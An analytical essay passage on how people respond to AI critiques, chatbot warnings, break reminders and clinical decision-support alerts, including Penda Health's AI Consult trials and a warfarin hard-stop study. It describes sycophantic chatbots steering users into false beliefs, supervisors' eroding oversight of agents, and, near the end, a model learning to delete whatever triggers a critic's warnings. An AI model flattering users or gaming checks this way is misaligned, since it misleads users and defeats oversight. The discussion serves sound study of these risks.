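There is little evidence yet on whether human attention has fallen that far. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have become more careful with code written by AI agents. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of the agents' pull requests without any human review. By early 2026 this had dropped to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written code. But the paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, and 40.1% of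 the agents' pull requests had no reviewer other than the developer who started the agent.

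## Critiques and warnings shown beside a chatbot's answer

When a critic comments on a chatbot's answer, the answer stays on the screen unchanged and the user has two AI opinions to weigh. A programmer who doubts an AI reviewer's comment can run the code, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has no comparable test.

### Microsoft's provocations

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested "provocations", their term for short AI-written critiques of AI suggestions. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research. Each of the 24 participants shortlisted either charities for a grant or bad films for a family movie night. An AI suggested criteria for ranking the candidates, such as how much money a charity had requested, and participants could edit, reweight or leave out each one.

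Twelve participants saw each criterion with a yellow box containing a critique of one or two sentences. One critique was that a criterion might exclude grants that help children indirectly. The other 12 saw the same criteria without the boxes.

Some participants used the critiques. One added keywords to a criterion, another gave Rotten Tomatoes scores less weight after wondering how many people had rated the films, and a third realized they had assumed a bigger grant would do proportionately more good. But a participant who already knew the subject said the critiques only repeated their own thoughts, and another said they habitually ignored text that looked like a warning.

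From the interviews and recordings, the researchers identified five things that affected how people responded:

- *Urgency.* Critiques could put off someone doing a quick job but suited a long, exploratory one.
- *Importance.* Participants wanted to think harder about giving away thousands of pounds than about choosing a film.
- *Expertise.* Newcomers learned from points that experts found obvious.
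- *Actionability.* Some wanted a button that would make the suggested change. Others valued critiques that only raised a question.
- *Responsibility.* People paid attention according to how accountable they felt for the result, and they disagreed about which stage needed their judgment.

The measurements provide much less evidence of an effect than the interviews. Participants took 155 actions with the critiques and 152 without. Their shortlists varied more with the critiques. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median overlap was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without for charities, and 0.55 with critiques and 0.77 without for films. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a more varied set of shortlists is not necessarily better.

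The critiques may have backfired on one question. Participants who saw them agreed less strongly that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1). They may have assumed that the critiques made their own checking unnecessary, as programmers may when an AI review finds no problems. But the researchers compared at least 30 questionnaire items, so one or two would probably have differed by chance.

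The study is too small to give a useful effect size. With 12 people in each group, it had only a 47% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). The overall questionnaire scores differed by just under 0.5 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.8. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 70 people per group. Drosos and colleagues mention low statistical power as one reason for their null results, but the group without critiques scored higher on both questionnaires about reflection, so a larger study might have confirmed a difference in the wrong direction. Even a precise result would not give the net correction, because there was no right or wrong shortlist.

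### Second opinions

Questions with known answers allow a better test. *Does More Advice Help?* describes three randomized experiments in which people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave a verdict on each review and got 15 right. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's verdict, without reasons.

With second opinions from people who usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted its wrong verdicts 12.0 percentage points less often and its right verdicts 6.1 points less often. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found no significant change in overall accuracy, as one would expect from these figures. By Reitich's condition, these second opinions improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time, and this AI was right 75% of the time. Most current chatbots do much better than 75% on easy questions,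 so a routine second opinion on those would probably do more harm than good.

The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same opinions but told some participants that the opinions came from another AI. The label made no significant difference. In the third, with 336 people, second opinions appeared only on request, and just over a third of those who could request one did. Among the 31 who asked for opinions from people who usually agreed with the AI, acceptance of wrong verdicts was 47%, compared with 61% among people matched on age and education who had no second opinions. Acceptance of right verdicts hardly differed. This is the most favourable result of the three, but people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful anyway, and the matching doesn't rule that out.

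A second adviser can also make a mistake harder to correct. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from two AIs. When a team's answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to take the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

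More advisers do not necessarily help. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Participants made a prediction, read each AI's verdict and reasons, and then predicted again. They were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further improvement. People relied too much on the AIs when they strongly agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused participants.

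### Devil's advocates, sources and questions

A critic that always argues against the answer would have the same problem as the second opinions shown on every task. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this by choosing the argument to suit the user. People who trusted the AI too much saw reasons its answer might be wrong, and people who trusted it too little saw reasons it might be right. In the last experiment, which used a small Llama model and 30 people per group, users whose trust was very high or very low at the time of a decision were correct 67.8% of the time with the adaptive arguments and 58.4% without them. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the opposing arguments, since the supporting ones could also have produced it.

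Devil's advocates may also help in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI argued against the prevailing view in group discussions. One junior member felt less alone in having a different opinion, but another thought the effort was wasted if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

Other additions to an answer affect reliance in different ways. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with prepared chatbot answers. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added AI-written analyses to predictions of income and reoffending. The table shows their results beside those for the second opinions from people who usually agreed with the AI.

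| What users saw | Reliance on wrong answers | Reliance on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion on every task | Down 12.0 points | Down 6.1 points |
| Second opinion on request | Down 14 points | Little change |
| Explanation of the answer | Up | Up |
| Sources for the answer | Down | Up |
| AI-written analysis | No significant change | No significant change |

Only sources clearly improved both kinds of reliance, probably because a source gives the user something to check, while an explanation can make a wrong answer sound better. A critic might therefore do more good by linking to the passage that contradicts an answer than by arguing against it at length.

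Some designs try to make users think before they accept an answer. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about meals for managing diabetes. People answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and finally saw it again with one of six kinds of support. The published counts of answers before and after AI advice show how badly people told good suggestions from bad:

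- When the person was wrong and the AI was right, the person switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%).
- When the person was right and the AI was wrong, the person switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%).

Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, although the AI alone was right 77.5% of the time. People's accuracy improved significantly when they saw the AI's confidence beside their own, but not when they received AI-written questions asking them to reflect or only entered their own confidence. With only 18 people per design, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Earlier experiments were more encouraging. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that designs that encourage deliberation can reduce reliance on wrong answers, although users like them less.

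The simplest notice is a permanent line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on false chatbot answers and found that such general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a general warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better, probably because users then know which answers to check.

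### How flattery misleads a rational user

People can recover more easily from a single wrong answer than from a long conversation in which a chatbot keeps agreeing with a false belief. Journalists have described users who came to believe that they had made great mathematical discoveries or were living in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how even someone who reasons perfectly could come to hold such beliefs.

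The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts out undecided. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
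3. It reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A flattering one picks whatever supports what the user just said, and invents it if neither fact does.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in favour of the claim it supports. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has received 12 more replies for it than against it, because the odds have to reach 99 and 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. It is rare with an impartial chatbot because most replies support the truth. If a flattering chatbot's early replies happen to support the false claim, the user becomes more likely to state that claim, and the chatbot then gives it more support.

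The paper plots most of its results without printing the numbers, so the values in the table are calculated from its model. They give the chance that the user ever becomes 99% sure of the false claim if the conversation has no time limit. The paper's simulations stopped after 100 rounds, so their rates should be the same or somewhat lower.

| Share of replies that flatter | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
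|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

The 50% agrees with the paper's figure. A chatbot that always flatters gives the user no information about the world, so she is equally likely to end up believing the true claim or the false one. Chandra and colleagues say that the opinion she states first decides which she ends up believing. In their model that is only roughly true, because she can still change her mind early on. By the same calculation, a user whose first statement is false ends up deluded about 74% of the time.

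The right-hand column is more surprising, because there every reply is true. When the user states the false claim, a chatbot that always flatters can support it honestly if at least one of its two facts does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she states the true claim, it has to contradict her only if both facts favour the false one, which happens 16% of the time. If *p* is her belief in the false claim, the chance that the next reply supports it is

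0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 + 0.48*p*

When *p* is above about 71%, true facts are more likely than not to push her further from the truth. Making chatbots more factual helps a great deal, but they can still mislead by leaving things out.

It is unclear where real chatbots belong in the table. Chandra and colleagues cite SycEval for their estimate that leading models flatter 50–70% of the time, but most of the changes SycEval counted were corrections, which are not flattery as the simulation defines it. The simulated user also has no friends, books or other websites to consult, so the simulation probably exaggerates the risk for people who do.

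### Warnings about flattery

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user. She now knows exactly how a flattering chatbot chooses its replies, but has to estimate from the conversation how often it flatters her. If the chatbot nearly always agrees with her, she soon notices and stops treating its agreement as evidence. She still gives a lot of weight to a reply that contradicts her, because a flatterer would have avoided it.

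The warning makes spirals far rarer. When a chatbot that invents facts flatters in 10–50% of its replies, spirals are still more common than with an impartial chatbot, because the user has good reason to keep listening but can't tell which agreements are honest. From about 60%, the flattery is easy to detect, and spirals become less common than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts helps an unwarned user but leaves a warned user slightly worse off, probably because selective truth shows fewer signs of flattery than invention does.

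The remaining risk is small for a user who starts undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot behaves, including how common each level of flattery is. Averaged over those levels, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. If it happened more often, her 99% confidence would not be justified. The paper's title is therefore accurate, but warned users rarely spiral. Chandra and colleagues reply that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

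A real warning would probably do less than the simulated one. Users can't learn from a notice exactly how a chatbot picks its replies, and few people could do the calculations. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but this didn't stop the spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it. A critic that supplied the missing facts might do more than a warning, because the user could weigh them against what the chatbot chose to present.

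### Break reminders and ended conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. The reminders didn't dispute anything the chatbot had said, and users could dismiss them and carry on. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table tested such reminders, though their review is about false answers, not long sessions.

Chandra and colleagues did not simulate breaks either, but their model suggests that a break would help only if the user came across independent evidence during it. Time alone changes nothing, because she returns with the same belief and receives the same flattery. Suppose she is 77% sure of a falsehood and her chatbot always flatters but reports only true facts. Her chance of eventually becoming 99% sure is about 57%. If she learns two facts elsewhere that support the truth, each as strong as one of the chatbot's, her belief falls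 to 60% and her chance of reaching 99% falls to about 27%. By this reasoning, a reminder that suggests talking to somebody else should work better than one that only suggests a rest.

Ending the conversation is closer to a binding check than showing a notice, because the user can't send another message in that conversation. But the restriction may not last long. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, who could still start a new conversation at once or edit an earlier message. In the model, starting again would not help a deluded user, because she would still hold the false belief. With a real chatbot it might help somewhat, since the chatbot would no longer be building on the earlier exchanges.

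Ending a conversation can also do harm that a notice can't. It interrupts someone who may be in distress, and it stops the chatbot from correcting what it said earlier. Anthropic told its models not to end conversations with users who might be about to hurt themselves or others. An abrupt ending is therefore riskiest for a user close to acting on a delusion, who also most needs the flattery to stop. It would be better for the chatbot to stop flattering the user and stay in the conversation.

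### Attention as a limit on advice

All of these notices depend on a person who reads them and thinks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies now build AI agents wears down that capacity. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent takes many actions quickly, and nobody can foresee every mistake in testing, so a person has to supervise it while it works.
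2. The person receives long records and repeated requests for approval, and begins to approve without reading closely.
3. With less practice at the task itself, the person loses the skill and the awareness of the situation needed to notice a serious mistake.
4. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which weakens supervision further.

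The third step comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator becomes less prepared for its rare failures.

The evidence is strongest for the second step. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Programmers also report growing bored and distant from the code. For the third step, the paper relies mostly on studies of other kinds of automation and on early work with AI, including one finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Weaker connectivity during an easier task doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to do the harder one. The fourth step is a prediction, described in the paper as a potential feedback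 loop.

But some evidence suggests that people can become more careful with experience. Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of AI agents' pull requests rose, although a recorded review may still be careless. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were hardly passive either, since they missed correct AI advice more often than wrong advice misled them. However, they were playing a short game, and people who approve an agent's actions all day may behave differently.

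Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts and the person has to keep up. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired supervisor may not read them. The same problem applies to an advisory critic, since its comments give that supervisor more to read.

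People's limited attention would restrict how much advice they can use even if it never declined. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that one supervisor cannot review every decision made by many continuously running agents, and therefore needs rules for when an agent should stop and ask. Fewer, better-chosen comments would solve the problem if time is the only limit, but if supervision also erodes skill, the supervisor would also need regular practice at the task without AI.

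Several of the paper's proposals do not depend on how alert the supervisor feels. Organizations could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and choose supervisors who don't benefit when an agent's work is approved. Other proposals require more effort from users, such as recording their own decision before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike this, and Chen and colleagues' experiment with reflective questions shows that extra effort does not always improve decisions.

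One proposal, which would also test the central claim, is for an organization to plant known errors in an agent's work and record how many the supervisor catches. A supervisor may disagree with the agent less often because the agent has improved, but one who misses more planted errors of the same difficulty is supervising less well. If the catch rate recovers after a day off, the problem is fatigue. If it keeps falling over months, and doesn't fall among similar people who do the task themselves, supervision is probably eroding skill.

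## Clinical advice that interrupts without blocking

Clinicians handle automated advice all day, often while a patient waits. They can usually dismiss it, but a wrong decision about a warning can hurt someone. Their records therefore show how people treat advice during real work, which short experiments with chatbots can't.

Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses a language model in this way. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's electronic record as the officer fills it in and points out possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) measured its effects in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. OpenAI paid for the study, and the researchers worked at OpenAI, Penda and the Nairobi county government.

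### From a button to a traffic light

The first version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of its responses, rated 85 of them good or outstanding and found none unsafe. But the team also noted many cases in which an officer didn't act on correct, usable advice.

The second version, from January 2025, needs no click. Whenever the officer finishes one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines), OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews everything entered so far. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

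- *Green* means no concerns and appears as a checkmark.
- *Yellow* means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- *Red* means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

A red warning is a soft stop, since an officer who has acknowledged it can leave the record exactly as it was.

Penda had to get many details right before officers could use the tool. It first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice that arrives after a decision is hard to use. Officers also wasted time waiting for warnings that never came, so the tool now shows a green checkmark.

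Penda took several attempts to set the threshold for a red warning. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always trigger one. Early versions also gave red warnings for gaps in the patient's history. Those warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required Penda's officers to take far longer histories than they normally did, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

### Fewer errors in the records

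From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The comparison included 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. For officers without access, the tool ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table shows how much less often officers with AI Consult made these errors. The first month was for getting used to the tool.

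| Type of error | First month | Main period | Visits per error avoided, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The actual error rates follow from the last two columns. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits is a drop of 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the original rate, the panel must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. For diagnosis, the rates were about 35% and 29%. AI Consult clearly helped, but the panel still found errors in roughly half of treatments.

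The panel saw only the records, which probably exaggerates some of the benefit. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 for their colleagues. A longer note makes the history look better even if the officer asked the patient the same questions. Longer notes can't so easily explain the drop in wrong prescriptions, which the record shows directly.

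Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect, but it is unlikely to create a false one because the raters didn't know who had the tool.

The improvement came with longer visits. Officers spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest where the tool had reviewed the record most often.

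### Warnings left in red

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last rating of any part of the record was still red. At the start, this rate was 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings. Requiring officers to acknowledge a red warning had therefore barely changed what they did.

Some clinicians may never have seen the warnings. In the first month, the tool was often slow and red warnings did not always appear. During that month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had repeatedly recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Penda couldn't establish whether the treating clinician saw those warnings. The left-in-red rate also doesn't distinguish unread warnings from rejected ones.

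Penda then made the tool faster and began what it called active deployment:

- Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how they used the tool, and officers received individual coaching.
- Training sessions discussed real cases in which an officer had acted on a red warning.
- Coaches asked officers to fill in the record during the visit. Some had been doing it after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine.
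- Each officer received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues, which surprised many of them.
- Managers publicly recognized officers and clinics that used the tool well.

The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The most responsive tenth of officers went from leaving about 20% or less of visits in red to leaving none, while the least responsive tenth slipped back towards the end. The study cannot separate the effect of coaching from the effects of faster software and practice, because all three happened at the same time.

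Officers also began to make fewer mistakes before the tool gave any feedback. The share of visits in which its first verdict on some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share for officers without the tool stayed at 45–50%. By the end, officers with the tool must have cleared the red verdicts in at least 15 of every 35 visits (43%) that began with one. But officers who saw no warnings also did so in at least a tenth of theirs, presumably by finishing the record. Counting every cleared warning as a success for the tool would therefore overstate its influence.

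Rewarding officers for clearing red warnings also rewards them for satisfying GPT-4o, which may be wrong. The physicians who rated the visits found treatment errors in 68.1% of those left in red, 54.0% of those left in yellow and 33.6% of those left in green. Diagnosis errors followed a similar pattern. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so pressing officers to clear those warnings would have served little purpose. A third of the green visits had treatment errors, so a green checkmark was weak evidence that the treatment was right.

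### A randomized trial of patient outcomes

Better records matter mainly if patients do better. Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in how patients felt afterward. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the tool improved patient outcomes in a randomized trial at all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis.

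The trial ran from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers, and its main analysis covered 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

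After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the effect because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, the AI group included 329 of 353 patients at the Kawangware clinic but only 90 of 675 at the Pipeline clinic.

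The tool may still have a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Only about 2% of patients had treatment failure without the tool, so there were few failures for it to prevent.

A 14-day check may also be too early to catch some harms. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Without the warning, the child might have passed the 14-day check and become seriously ill later.

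The clearest finding about advice comes from 1,000 red warnings that a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed:

| Panel's finding | Share of red warnings |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |
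| Officer's decision about the advice was unjustified | 71.6% |

Outright refusals can account for at most 232 of the 716 unjustified decisions. At least 484 came from officers who followed the advice fully or partly, and since only 195 followed it fully, at least 289 involved partial compliance. Someone who counted any change as uptake would have reported 76.8% uptake and missed most of the unjustified decisions. For instance, an officer who orders a recommended test but keeps the wrong prescription has responded to the warning without correcting the error.

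Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives for following the advice, unlike Penda in its earlier rollout. This might explain why so many officers followed it only partly, but nobody has tested that by randomly assigning officers to receive coaching. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably just been using AI Consult. If they kept the habits they had learned, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

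The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the earlier study may have been temporary.

### Ordinary hospital alerts

Hospitals have used simpler warnings for decades. When a doctor enters a prescription, the ordering software checks it against a set of rules and shows an alert if, for example, two drugs interact. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites dismissal rates of 49–96% for drug safety alerts. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, and according to the study, such rates have stayed high for 20 years.

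A high override rate doesn't show that doctors were careless. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, treat the number of overrides and their appropriateness as separate questions. A system with a lower override rate can still have a larger share of inappropriate overrides. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, so doctors there could have correctly overridden nine in ten. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts. Doctors using MedGuard, a more selective system, overrode only 38.7% of 1,409 alerts, but reviewers considered just 2.2% of those overrides appropriate.

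Some overrides only postpone a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In about 88% of the overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient first. All three are sensible responses if the doctor remembers to do them.

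#### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts may stop reading them, which is called alert fatigue. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm. *Using shared clinical decision support* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which doctors paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them. But busy visits with complicated patients also produce more alerts, so the number of alerts may not be the only cause.

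Doctors don't always become less responsive to an alert as it repeats. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a narrowly targeted alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted it 60–66% of the time each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend.

The doctor's knowledge of the patient seems to have mattered much more. When the patient had taken such a painkiller before, doctors accepted the alert only 40% of the time. Subtracting those cases from the total leaves 949 alerts, of which doctors accepted 912, or 96%. A doctor may reasonably discount a warning about a drug the patient has already tolerated, though past tolerance doesn't guarantee the next course will be safe. A better alert would take earlier prescriptions into account and explain why the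 risk remains.

Hospitals also have to maintain their alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to verify a patient's home medicines that fired when doctors opened the form before the pharmacist had finished with it, so they could do nothing useful in response. Training doctors would not have fixed the alert, and each time it fired, it gave them another reason to dismiss the next one.

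### A nearly hard stop

If doctors dismiss most warnings, a hospital can turn the important ones into hard stops, which clinicians can bypass only through an exception. Hard stops are increasingly common but can cause problems, according to *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018).

Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert of this kind at two hospitals in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007 and published the trial in 2010. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. For half of the nearly 2,000 clinicians in the trial, the software blocked an order for one drug if the patient was already receiving the other. For the rest, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the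 risk, which was the hospitals' existing practice.

The researchers called it a "nearly" hard stop because it had two exits. A clinician could phone the pharmacy, or could enter that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exit only seven times. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, give the main results:

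| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that met the alert's conditions | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |
| Harmful delays or omissions reported | 4 patients | None reported |

Strom and Schinnar say that clinicians facing the stop were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is a reduction in the odds. With the stop, 42.8% reordered, compared with 86.5% without it, so reordering fell by about half. The ten-minute limit may have made the pharmacist's call look less effective than it was, because a clinician who changed the prescription after a later call would still have counted as reordering. The stop's effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, which suggests that people can become used to a blocking alert too.

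The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive preventive treatment with it. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Strom told Fierce Healthcare, in *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*, that the alert "actually hurt people". But his review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, so it is more accurate to say the alert put them at risk.

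The university's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether researchers could ethically withhold it from half the clinicians. About six months later, the board ended the trial to protect the patients whose clinicians had the alert.

### The costs of dismissible and blocking warnings

The trial compared a blocking alert with a phone call, so it doesn't show how much better blocking works than an ordinary pop-up. Like most measures of uptake, its compliance figures also don't separate good decisions from bad ones, since the "desired response" included wrongly giving up on a necessary drug as well as avoiding a dangerous combination.

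If the 43.7-point difference in responses applied to patients as well as to orders, the stop would have kept about 23 of the 52 patients from receiving both drugs, while causing four delays. It would then have prevented more serious harm than it caused if a serious bleed from the combination was more than about 18% as likely as serious harm from a delay. Strom and Schinnar could not say whether that was so, because nobody had reviewed the records of the patients who received both drugs.

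This gap in the evidence favours dismissible warnings. A hospital can trace a delayed treatment to the alert that blocked it, but if a doctor dismisses a warning and the patient later bleeds, the bleeding may look like an ordinary complication. The ethics board may still have been right to stop the trial, but it knew of four delays and had no count of the bleeds that the alert had prevented.

False alarms from dismissible warnings mostly waste clinicians' time and lead them to stop reading the warnings. A false alarm from a hard stop, which blocks the order, also delays a correct treatment until someone grants an exception. Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman. A hard stop works well there because the order is almost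 never right. The warfarin combination was usually a mistake but sometimes necessary, and a fixed rule could not separate the two cases.

The ways to get past an alert need as much care as the rule that triggers it. The Philadelphia alert included instructions for obtaining the antibiotic in an urgent case, but its only instruction for a clinician ordering warfarin was to discontinue the antibiotic first, which was no help if the patient needed both. This may be why two of the four patients missed doses of warfarin.

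### Applying the clinical evidence to AI outputs

Clinicians are responsible for what happens to the patient, and they often know things that aren't in the record. One officer at Penda complained that AI Consult kept giving red warnings about injections even after the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. An AI model that revises its own answer usually works from the same text as its critic, so it has less additional information that could justify rejecting the critic's advice. An agent that has run a test or opened a file the critic never saw is more like the officer.

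Alert fatigue probably also affects people who supervise AI systems, but it affects the systems themselves much less. A model that starts each task afresh has no record of false alarms from earlier tasks. It could still develop something like the doctors' habit of ignoring alerts if a developer trained it on many tasks in which ignoring the critic led to success.

Penda's coaching has no direct equivalent for a model, which isn't motivated by its standing among colleagues. A developer could reward the model in training for clearing a critic's warnings, but this would be riskier than ranking clinicians. A clinician who believes a warning is wrong has a professional reason to leave the record red, whereas a model rewarded only for clearing warnings might learn to delete whatever triggered them, whether or not it was a fault. The developer would need separate graders, as Korom and colleagues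 had, to check that the work improved.

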